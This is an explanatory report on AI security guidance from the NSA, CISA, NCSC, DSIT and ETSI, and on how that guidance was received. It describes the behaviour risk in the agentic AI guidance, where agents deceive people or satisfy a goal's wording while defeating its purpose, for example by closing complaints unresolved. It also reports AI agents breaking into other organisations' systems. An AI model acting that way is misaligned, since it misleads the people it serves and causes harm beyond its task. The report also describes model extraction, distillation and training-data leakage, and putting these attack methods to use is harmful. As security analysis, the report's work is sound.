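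Secure deletion means automatically and irrecoverably removing leftover models and encryption keys. If the contractor trained five trial versions on its reports and chose one, the other four are sensitive files that nobody is monitoring. Deleting them removes that risk, but the version in use is also sensitive because it was trained on the same reports.

This advice is also hard to reconcile with the recommendations to archive every release and to keep backups that nobody can change. The agencies don't explain how to do all three. One common solution is to encrypt each archived copy with its own key and destroy the key when the copy is due for deletion, which leaves the backup intact but unreadable.

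### Protecting the weights

The agencies call the weights "the essence of the AI system" because they are the product of costly computing power, data and engineering. That description fits an AI company's unreleased model well, but it fits the contractor's model less well because anyone can download the original for free. The contractor's fine-tuned version is worth stealing mainly for what it may have retained from the repair reports. Both versions need protection from tampering, which the agencies cover, but only the fine-tuned version needs to be kept secret.

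The agencies recommend encrypting the stored weights, so that someone who steals a disk gets only scrambled data. They recommend keeping the key separately in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it, so that a thief has to break into two places. The agencies also suggest storing the weights in such a module. This makes more sense as advice about the key, because these devices hold small secrets and a large model takes up many gigabytes.

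Encrypting stored files does not protect a model's weights while it is running on ordinary hardware, because the server must hold readable weights in memory to answer questions. A hacker with full control of the server can copy them. The agencies recommend keeping stored weights in an isolated enclave, a separate and tightly restricted part of the network. The contractor should put the running server there too, since its memory holds a readable copy.

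Isolation protects weights well because the files are so large. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The contractor's server normally sends out short summaries, so a transfer of that size should stand out. A thief could still spread the transfer over several months, which is why the agencies pair isolation with monitoring.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* also advises protecting the hardware against side channels, which are physical signals, such as power use or electromagnetic emissions, that can leak information. NIST cites researchers who recovered simple neural networks from such emissions. A spy agency may need this protection for its model, but a 200-person repair firm has more urgent things to buy.

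### What "model inversion" means

People and programs send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). The agencies advise customers to make sure that APIs return only the data a task requires, "to inhibit model inversion". They present this as a way to stop someone from extracting the model's weights, but "model inversion" doesn't normally mean extracting weights.

A thief who copies the weights file has the model itself. A rival without the file can query the model many times and train another model on the answers, producing an imitation with different weights. AI developers call this distillation. Someone else may query the model only to recover its training data.

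NIST defines model inversion as an attack on training data. The attacker reconstructs a typical example of a category the model has learned, such as a recognisable likeness of one person's face, but not an exact training record. NIST calls working out a model's weights or structure from its answers "model extraction", which is probably what the April guidance meant by "model inversion". NIST published these definitions a year after the guidance, but *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023, had already treated the reconstruction of a model and of its training data as separate dangers, and cited work on model inversion only for the data.

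Shorter, less detailed output can hinder both attacks. NIST notes that withholding details such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible words makes some attacks less effective. Other defences protect only one target. Differential privacy, for example, protects the training data by adding calculated noise during training, which limits what anyone can learn about a single record. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and it does not guarantee protection against model extraction. The contractor cares most about its reports, so it needs to know which target each defence protects.

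Private data is also easier to extract than the model itself. NIST cites work showing that a model cannot be extracted exactly through queries, and that building even an equivalent one generally takes too much computation to be practical. Researchers have recovered only parts of commercial language models this way, including one layer of weights. By contrast, NIST reports that certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8 percent, and that attackers extract more when they already know more. Someone with the first page of a repair report might get the contractor's fine-tuned model to supply the second, although the model might also make it up.

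### Large-scale copying through queries

Joyce had expected China to target American AI models. The largest campaigns that American companies and agencies described in 2026 relied on distillation, which doesn't require breaking into a developer's systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation.

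Encrypted storage, hardware keys, enclaves and two-person control do not stop someone from copying a model by querying its API, because that person never accesses the weights file. The April guidance addresses this threat in only a few lines. It advises customers to check the identity of everyone who uses the API, log questions and answers, and watch for rapid or repetitive queries and attempts to collect answers in bulk.

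Anthropic's figures work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy, honest customer could easily reach, so it isn't enough to watch each account separately. Anthropic found signs of coordination by comparing accounts, including shared payment methods, synchronised timing and identical patterns of use. The copiers also used resellers and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single company could see all the traffic. In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI therefore urged AI companies and cloud platforms to pool what they know, whereas the April guidance was written for one organisation watching its own system.

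A later discovery supports the April advice to return as little data as possible. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let them move reasoning traces, the working a model produces on the way to an answer, between models. These traces are valuable training material, and Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to obtain Claude's. An API that exposes them makes its model cheaper to imitate, even if the final answers are short.

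The evidence for the campaigns comes from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and argues in the same post for limits on chip exports to China. The White House made similar accusations in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander".

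Some dates in the September advisory also don't fit. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

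They also describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1 percent of its total, though it could count only what it detected on its own service. The case for large-scale copying is fairly strong, given how much detail Anthropic gives about accounts and methods, but how much the copiers gained is far less certain.

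In September, the agencies recommended that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the copies turn out worse. If a company wrongly suspects a customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it. The landing-gear firm should avoid this method, since its only users are its own staff and a false alarm could give a mechanic a misleading answer. It can instead block the suspicious account, as the agencies advised in April 2024.

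## How the guidance was received and used

The agencies that issued the November 2023 guidelines praised them more warmly than outside readers did. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called them a significant step towards a shared understanding of the risks in the NCSC's launch-day *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, and said security should not be "a postscript to development". Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, called the guidelines "a key milestone" in governments' commitment to AI that is secure by design. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US homeland security secretary, went furthest, describing a "historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting their customers.

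All three were promoting their own governments' work before anyone had tried it. Mayorkas's "must" was also too strong, because the guidance is not binding. Its broad support is easier to verify, since agencies from 18 countries signed it, including every G7 member, Chile, Nigeria and Singapore. Joyce's argument was already familiar to the British. Cameron had warned about the dangers of adding security to AI systems years later in a June 2023 speech, five months before Joyce wished the agencies could "rewind time".

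### Outside reviews of the November 2023 guidelines

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described the text as a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" and, at 20 pages, "the barest of outlines", and declined to call the agreement historic. According to the article, the text was still useful because a company could build its own security playbook from it or use it to teach newcomers. The article also noted that China had not signed, although it had joined the US, Britain and 25 other countries in a declaration on AI risks earlier that month.

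The agencies left tests of fairness outside the document's scope, but Kevin Surace, who chairs the security start-up Token, mistakenly praised the guidelines to SiliconANGLE for addressing bias in models.

Specialists were more interested in who is responsible for security. The US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine stressed in *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* that the agencies wanted developers to take primary responsibility rather than pass it to users. *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development*, published in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, compared this to cloud computing, where the vendor and the customer are each responsible for part of the system. Its reviewer also liked that the guidance covers a system's whole life, from design to operation.

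The advice was familiar, as critics complained, but the best reply is that organisations had known it for years without acting on it. Journal of Cyber Policy's *UK's NCSC Publishes "The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development"* called the contents "well-trodden best practices that people don't always follow", and predicted that companies would follow them unevenly because money is limited and AI development is fast. American officials made much the same point at a conference in September 2026. Starks reported that the FBI's Jason Bilnoski said the solutions to the difficulties AI poses aren't new, and that CISA's director, Nick Andersen, called the neglect of security basics a serious threat.

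Ordinary security measures are also practical. A firm that already installs patches promptly and limits each employee's access can extend those habits to an AI system without waiting for specialists it may not be able to hire. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this is worth the time, though it won't solve prompt injection.

Small firms have more reason to complain that the guidelines don't rank their advice, because a company without a security team needs someone to tell it what to do first. Companies with a security team can use threat modelling to set their own priorities, and no single ranking would suit both a hospital's scan reader and a shop's refund assistant, which face different dangers. But the NCSC later ranked defences against prompt injection, which shows that the agencies could have ranked their advice for at least some threats.

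Resilient Cyber's reviewer found a gap in the advice on supply chains. The agencies want providers to hold suppliers to a standard, but providers can't do this with the volunteers who maintain free, open-source software, because they aren't suppliers and owe their users nothing. The reviewer said a company should at least know which open-source parts it uses and manage them itself.

The guidelines also have no legal force, but they may gain some indirectly. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that many American laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and that what this means for AI is largely unsettled. The firm suggested that a regulator could use the guidelines as the baseline. If the shoe retailer's assistant gave out strangers' addresses, a regulator might ask why the assistant could read other customers' orders when 18 countries' agencies had advised against such access.

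### From guidelines to a British code and a European standard

The guidelines gained a more formal successor in May 2024, when Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code of practice for comment. DSIT said in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* that it had based the draft on the November 2023 guidelines. It also copied passages from them, including a list of points to consider when choosing a model. DSIT planned to take the finished code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which writes technical standards, as the basis for a global standard.

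According to DSIT's *Government response on cyber security for AI*, 80 percent of respondents supported the plan. They also repeatedly asked for more detail on how to carry it out, and warned that the market might lack the necessary skills. The trade association techUK (2024) was less supportive. Most of the members who contributed to its reply saw no need for a new national code, and the association wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI before deciding what else was needed.

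Industry is now using the earlier argument about familiar advice to oppose new rules. DSIT replied that AI differs from other software because of dangers such as data poisoning and prompt injection. Both sides have a point, because existing standards cover the servers and logins around a model well, but a company could meet them all without asking where its training data came from.

The final version, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), came out on 31 January 2025. The headings of five of its 13 principles match headings in the November 2023 guidelines word for word, including "Secure your supply chain" and "Document your data, models and prompts". The code is voluntary, but it is more precise than the guidelines. It separates what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do, and for most principles it names who is mainly responsible, such as the developer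 or the organisation running the system.

The landing-gear contractor, for example, counts as both developer and operator under the code, with the duties of each, because it adapts a free model and runs the result. If the free model is poorly documented, the contractor has to justify in writing its decision to use it, assess the risk, add protections and share the paperwork with its users. This is a reasonable answer to Resilient Cyber's objection, since the work falls on the firm that chose the model rather than on the volunteers who made it.

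The code also covers warnings to customers in more detail. Developers have to tell operators about threats they can't fix, and operators then pass this on to users. The warnings should describe the risks, the possible impact and what to do. A retailer with no security staff may still be unable to act on such a warning, but it would know what the AI company recommends. The code adds a fifth stage to the guidelines' four, covering the secure disposal of data and models.

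ETSI published a technical specification on the same subject in April 2025 and adopted a revised version as a full European standard on 8 December 2025. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the code's 13 principles and five stages, and cites the November 2023 guidelines under seven of the principles. Other principles draw on the guidelines without citing them. The one on monitoring a system's behaviour has a heading almost identical to theirs, and the one on updates repeats their advice to treat major updates as new versions and to offer customers previews.

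ETSI lists the guidelines as an "informative" reference, so a company can comply with the standard without reading them. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) credits both the guidelines and the British code, and says that standards bodies from more than 30 European countries took part in approving the standard. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards.

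ETSI presents the standard as a way to help companies meet the security requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. That would bring ideas from the guidelines closer to binding law than anything in the United States has. But helping companies comply with the Act does not make the standard part of it, and the standard will be hard to enforce until assessors agree on how to test compliance. In January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the method for assessing compliance was still in development.

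These documents cite the April 2024 guidance less. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists it as a reference, but credits it to CISA and doesn't mention the NSA unit that led it. ETSI's standard doesn't include it in its references. One likely reason is that the guidance is mainly for defence firms and others running AI on their own machines, while a general standard also has to suit companies that rent a model.

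### The NSA's later guidance

In May 2025, the NSA's AISC released joint guidance on protecting the data that organisations use to train and operate AI systems. This filled a gap, since the earlier documents' checks on model files can't detect poisoned training data. In December 2025, the NSA joined CISA, Australia's cyber agency and others in publishing principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations.

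On 30 April 2026 the NSA, CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services". It deals with AI agents, which act without a person approving each step. The NSA's press release (2026) lists five kinds of risk, four of which extend older concerns. An agent with too much access makes any break-in worse, careless set-up creates openings, connections between agents give attackers more ways in, and it is hard to establish who or what was responsible for a mistake.

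The remaining risk, which the agencies call behaviour, is newer. It includes agents that deceive people or satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. If the shoe retailer told its assistant to reduce the number of open complaints, the assistant might simply mark them all as closed. No attacker is involved, so a threat model that lists only attackers would miss this risk. The November 2023 guidelines included only a brief recommendation that teams consider unexpected behaviour.

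The agencies mainly advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep reassessing the threats and make named people accountable. The retailer, for example, might let its assistant draft refunds for a month before letting it issue any. The agencies also want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity practice, a position that reviewers found unexciting in 2023.

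### US policy since 2025

The phrase "secure by design" has remained in use in Washington since the change of administration. Early in his second term, President Trump rescinded several of President Biden's AI security initiatives, arguing that they held back innovation and focused too much on social harms such as misinformation. But in March 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration would make sure that new AI technologies are secure by design, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He presented security as a reason for other countries to buy American, saying that Chinese technology may be cheaper but "comes with a giant back-end bill". Joyce had used a similar argument about cost to persuade companies to fix their own products.

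The government has changed how it hopes to reach that goal. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a law to stop software makers from disclaiming liability for flaws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The strategy that replaced it in March 2026 places no direct obligations on businesses and aims to simplify existing rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Cairncross's office was also drafting a policy framework for building security into American AI products, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026).

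At a security conference in August 2026, Cairncross explained why he wanted to avoid regulation. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after the government finished writing it. He preferred a flexible arrangement in which companies and the government share information and adapt after each incident.

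This objection is fair when applied to rules about particular models or attacks, which do change within months, but weak when applied to rules requiring the basics. Most of the advice in the November 2023 guidelines was already old when the agencies published it, and ETSI was still writing much of it into a standard two years later. If the advice is as familiar as its critics say, a law based on it should go out of date slowly.

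The NSA has also taken on work beyond giving advice. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing AI models, although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Testing could reveal flaws that a developer's own staff had missed, but it takes place after the model is built, whereas secure by design is meant to influence earlier decisions.

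### The 2026 reorganisation of the NSA

In September 2026 the NSA began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, cites anonymous sources who said that the director, General Joshua Rudd, gave the agency 30 days to start the changes and wants intelligence to reach the battlefield faster. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, also expected the work to begin in October. A former official told Matishak that the centers should be fully operational by January 2027.

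The effect on the AISC is unknown. Matishak's report doesn't mention the unit, and his sources could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where Nakasone had placed it in 2023. The AISC could plausibly go to the new center for AI or the one for cybersecurity, and the choice may matter for firms like the landing-gear contractor. Advising outside companies would probably be part of the cybersecurity center's normal work, but it might be a sideline for an AI center devoted mainly to helping the NSA use AI.

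Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reports that Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said the result would depend on how the agency carried it out. His caution has some basis, since current and former officials told Matishak that the agency's last reorganisation on this scale, about a decade ago, had failed and left more bureaucratic confusion. Nakasone now sits on OpenAI's board, so he also has an interest in how the NSA deals with AI companies.

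### Evidence of adoption and effect

IFF Research's *AI cyber security project showcase* (2025) reports on telephone interviews with British businesses in January and February 2024. Among those using AI, 14 percent had not considered cybersecurity for AI, and 47 percent had no specific arrangements for AI risks. The interviews took place within three months of the November 2023 guidelines and before the April 2024 guidance, so the results are best treated as a baseline. Repeating the same questions today would show whether practice has changed, but would not explain why.

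Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers questioned 50 companies that sell AI security services for a later survey, reported in DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Of the companies, 92 percent had heard of the British code. Half named it unprompted as something they refer to when creating or selling their services, and 48 percent named the ETSI standard. Only 16 percent said they refer to the code when dealing with clients.

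On average, sellers who knew of these documents rated the documents' expected influence at 6.1 out of 10. Many who gave high scores said the code confirmed what they already did. Some of the others weren't sure whether it contained anything new or just summarised existing guidance, and SiliconANGLE's reviewer had felt much the same about the guidelines.

These figures show that the ideas have reached the people who sell security, but they provide little evidence about the people who build AI. The sample was small and not statistically representative, and companies that sell AI security have a reason to know the official documents. They also have a reason to favour new laws, which 51 percent said would encourage them to expand what they offer, while 70 percent said the same of greater demand from clients. When clients showed little interest, sellers commonly said those clients did not see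 security as a priority or underestimated the risk of a breach.

None of this shows that the guidance has prevented break-ins. According to DSIT's report, 43 percent of British businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, but that figure covers all cyberattacks, not just those on AI systems. A better test would compare the number of successful attacks on AI systems at firms that followed the guidance with the number at similar firms that didn't.

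OpenAI and Anthropic both contributed to the November 2023 guidelines, and both have since had AI systems break into other organisations. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and Starks reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, in which one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems. These cases don't prove that the advice is bad, since either company may have ignored part of it, and nobody knows how many incidents the advice has prevented.

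Even a good comparison of reported breaches would need careful interpretation, because a company that follows the guidelines' advice on logging and monitoring may detect and report more breaches than a careless competitor.
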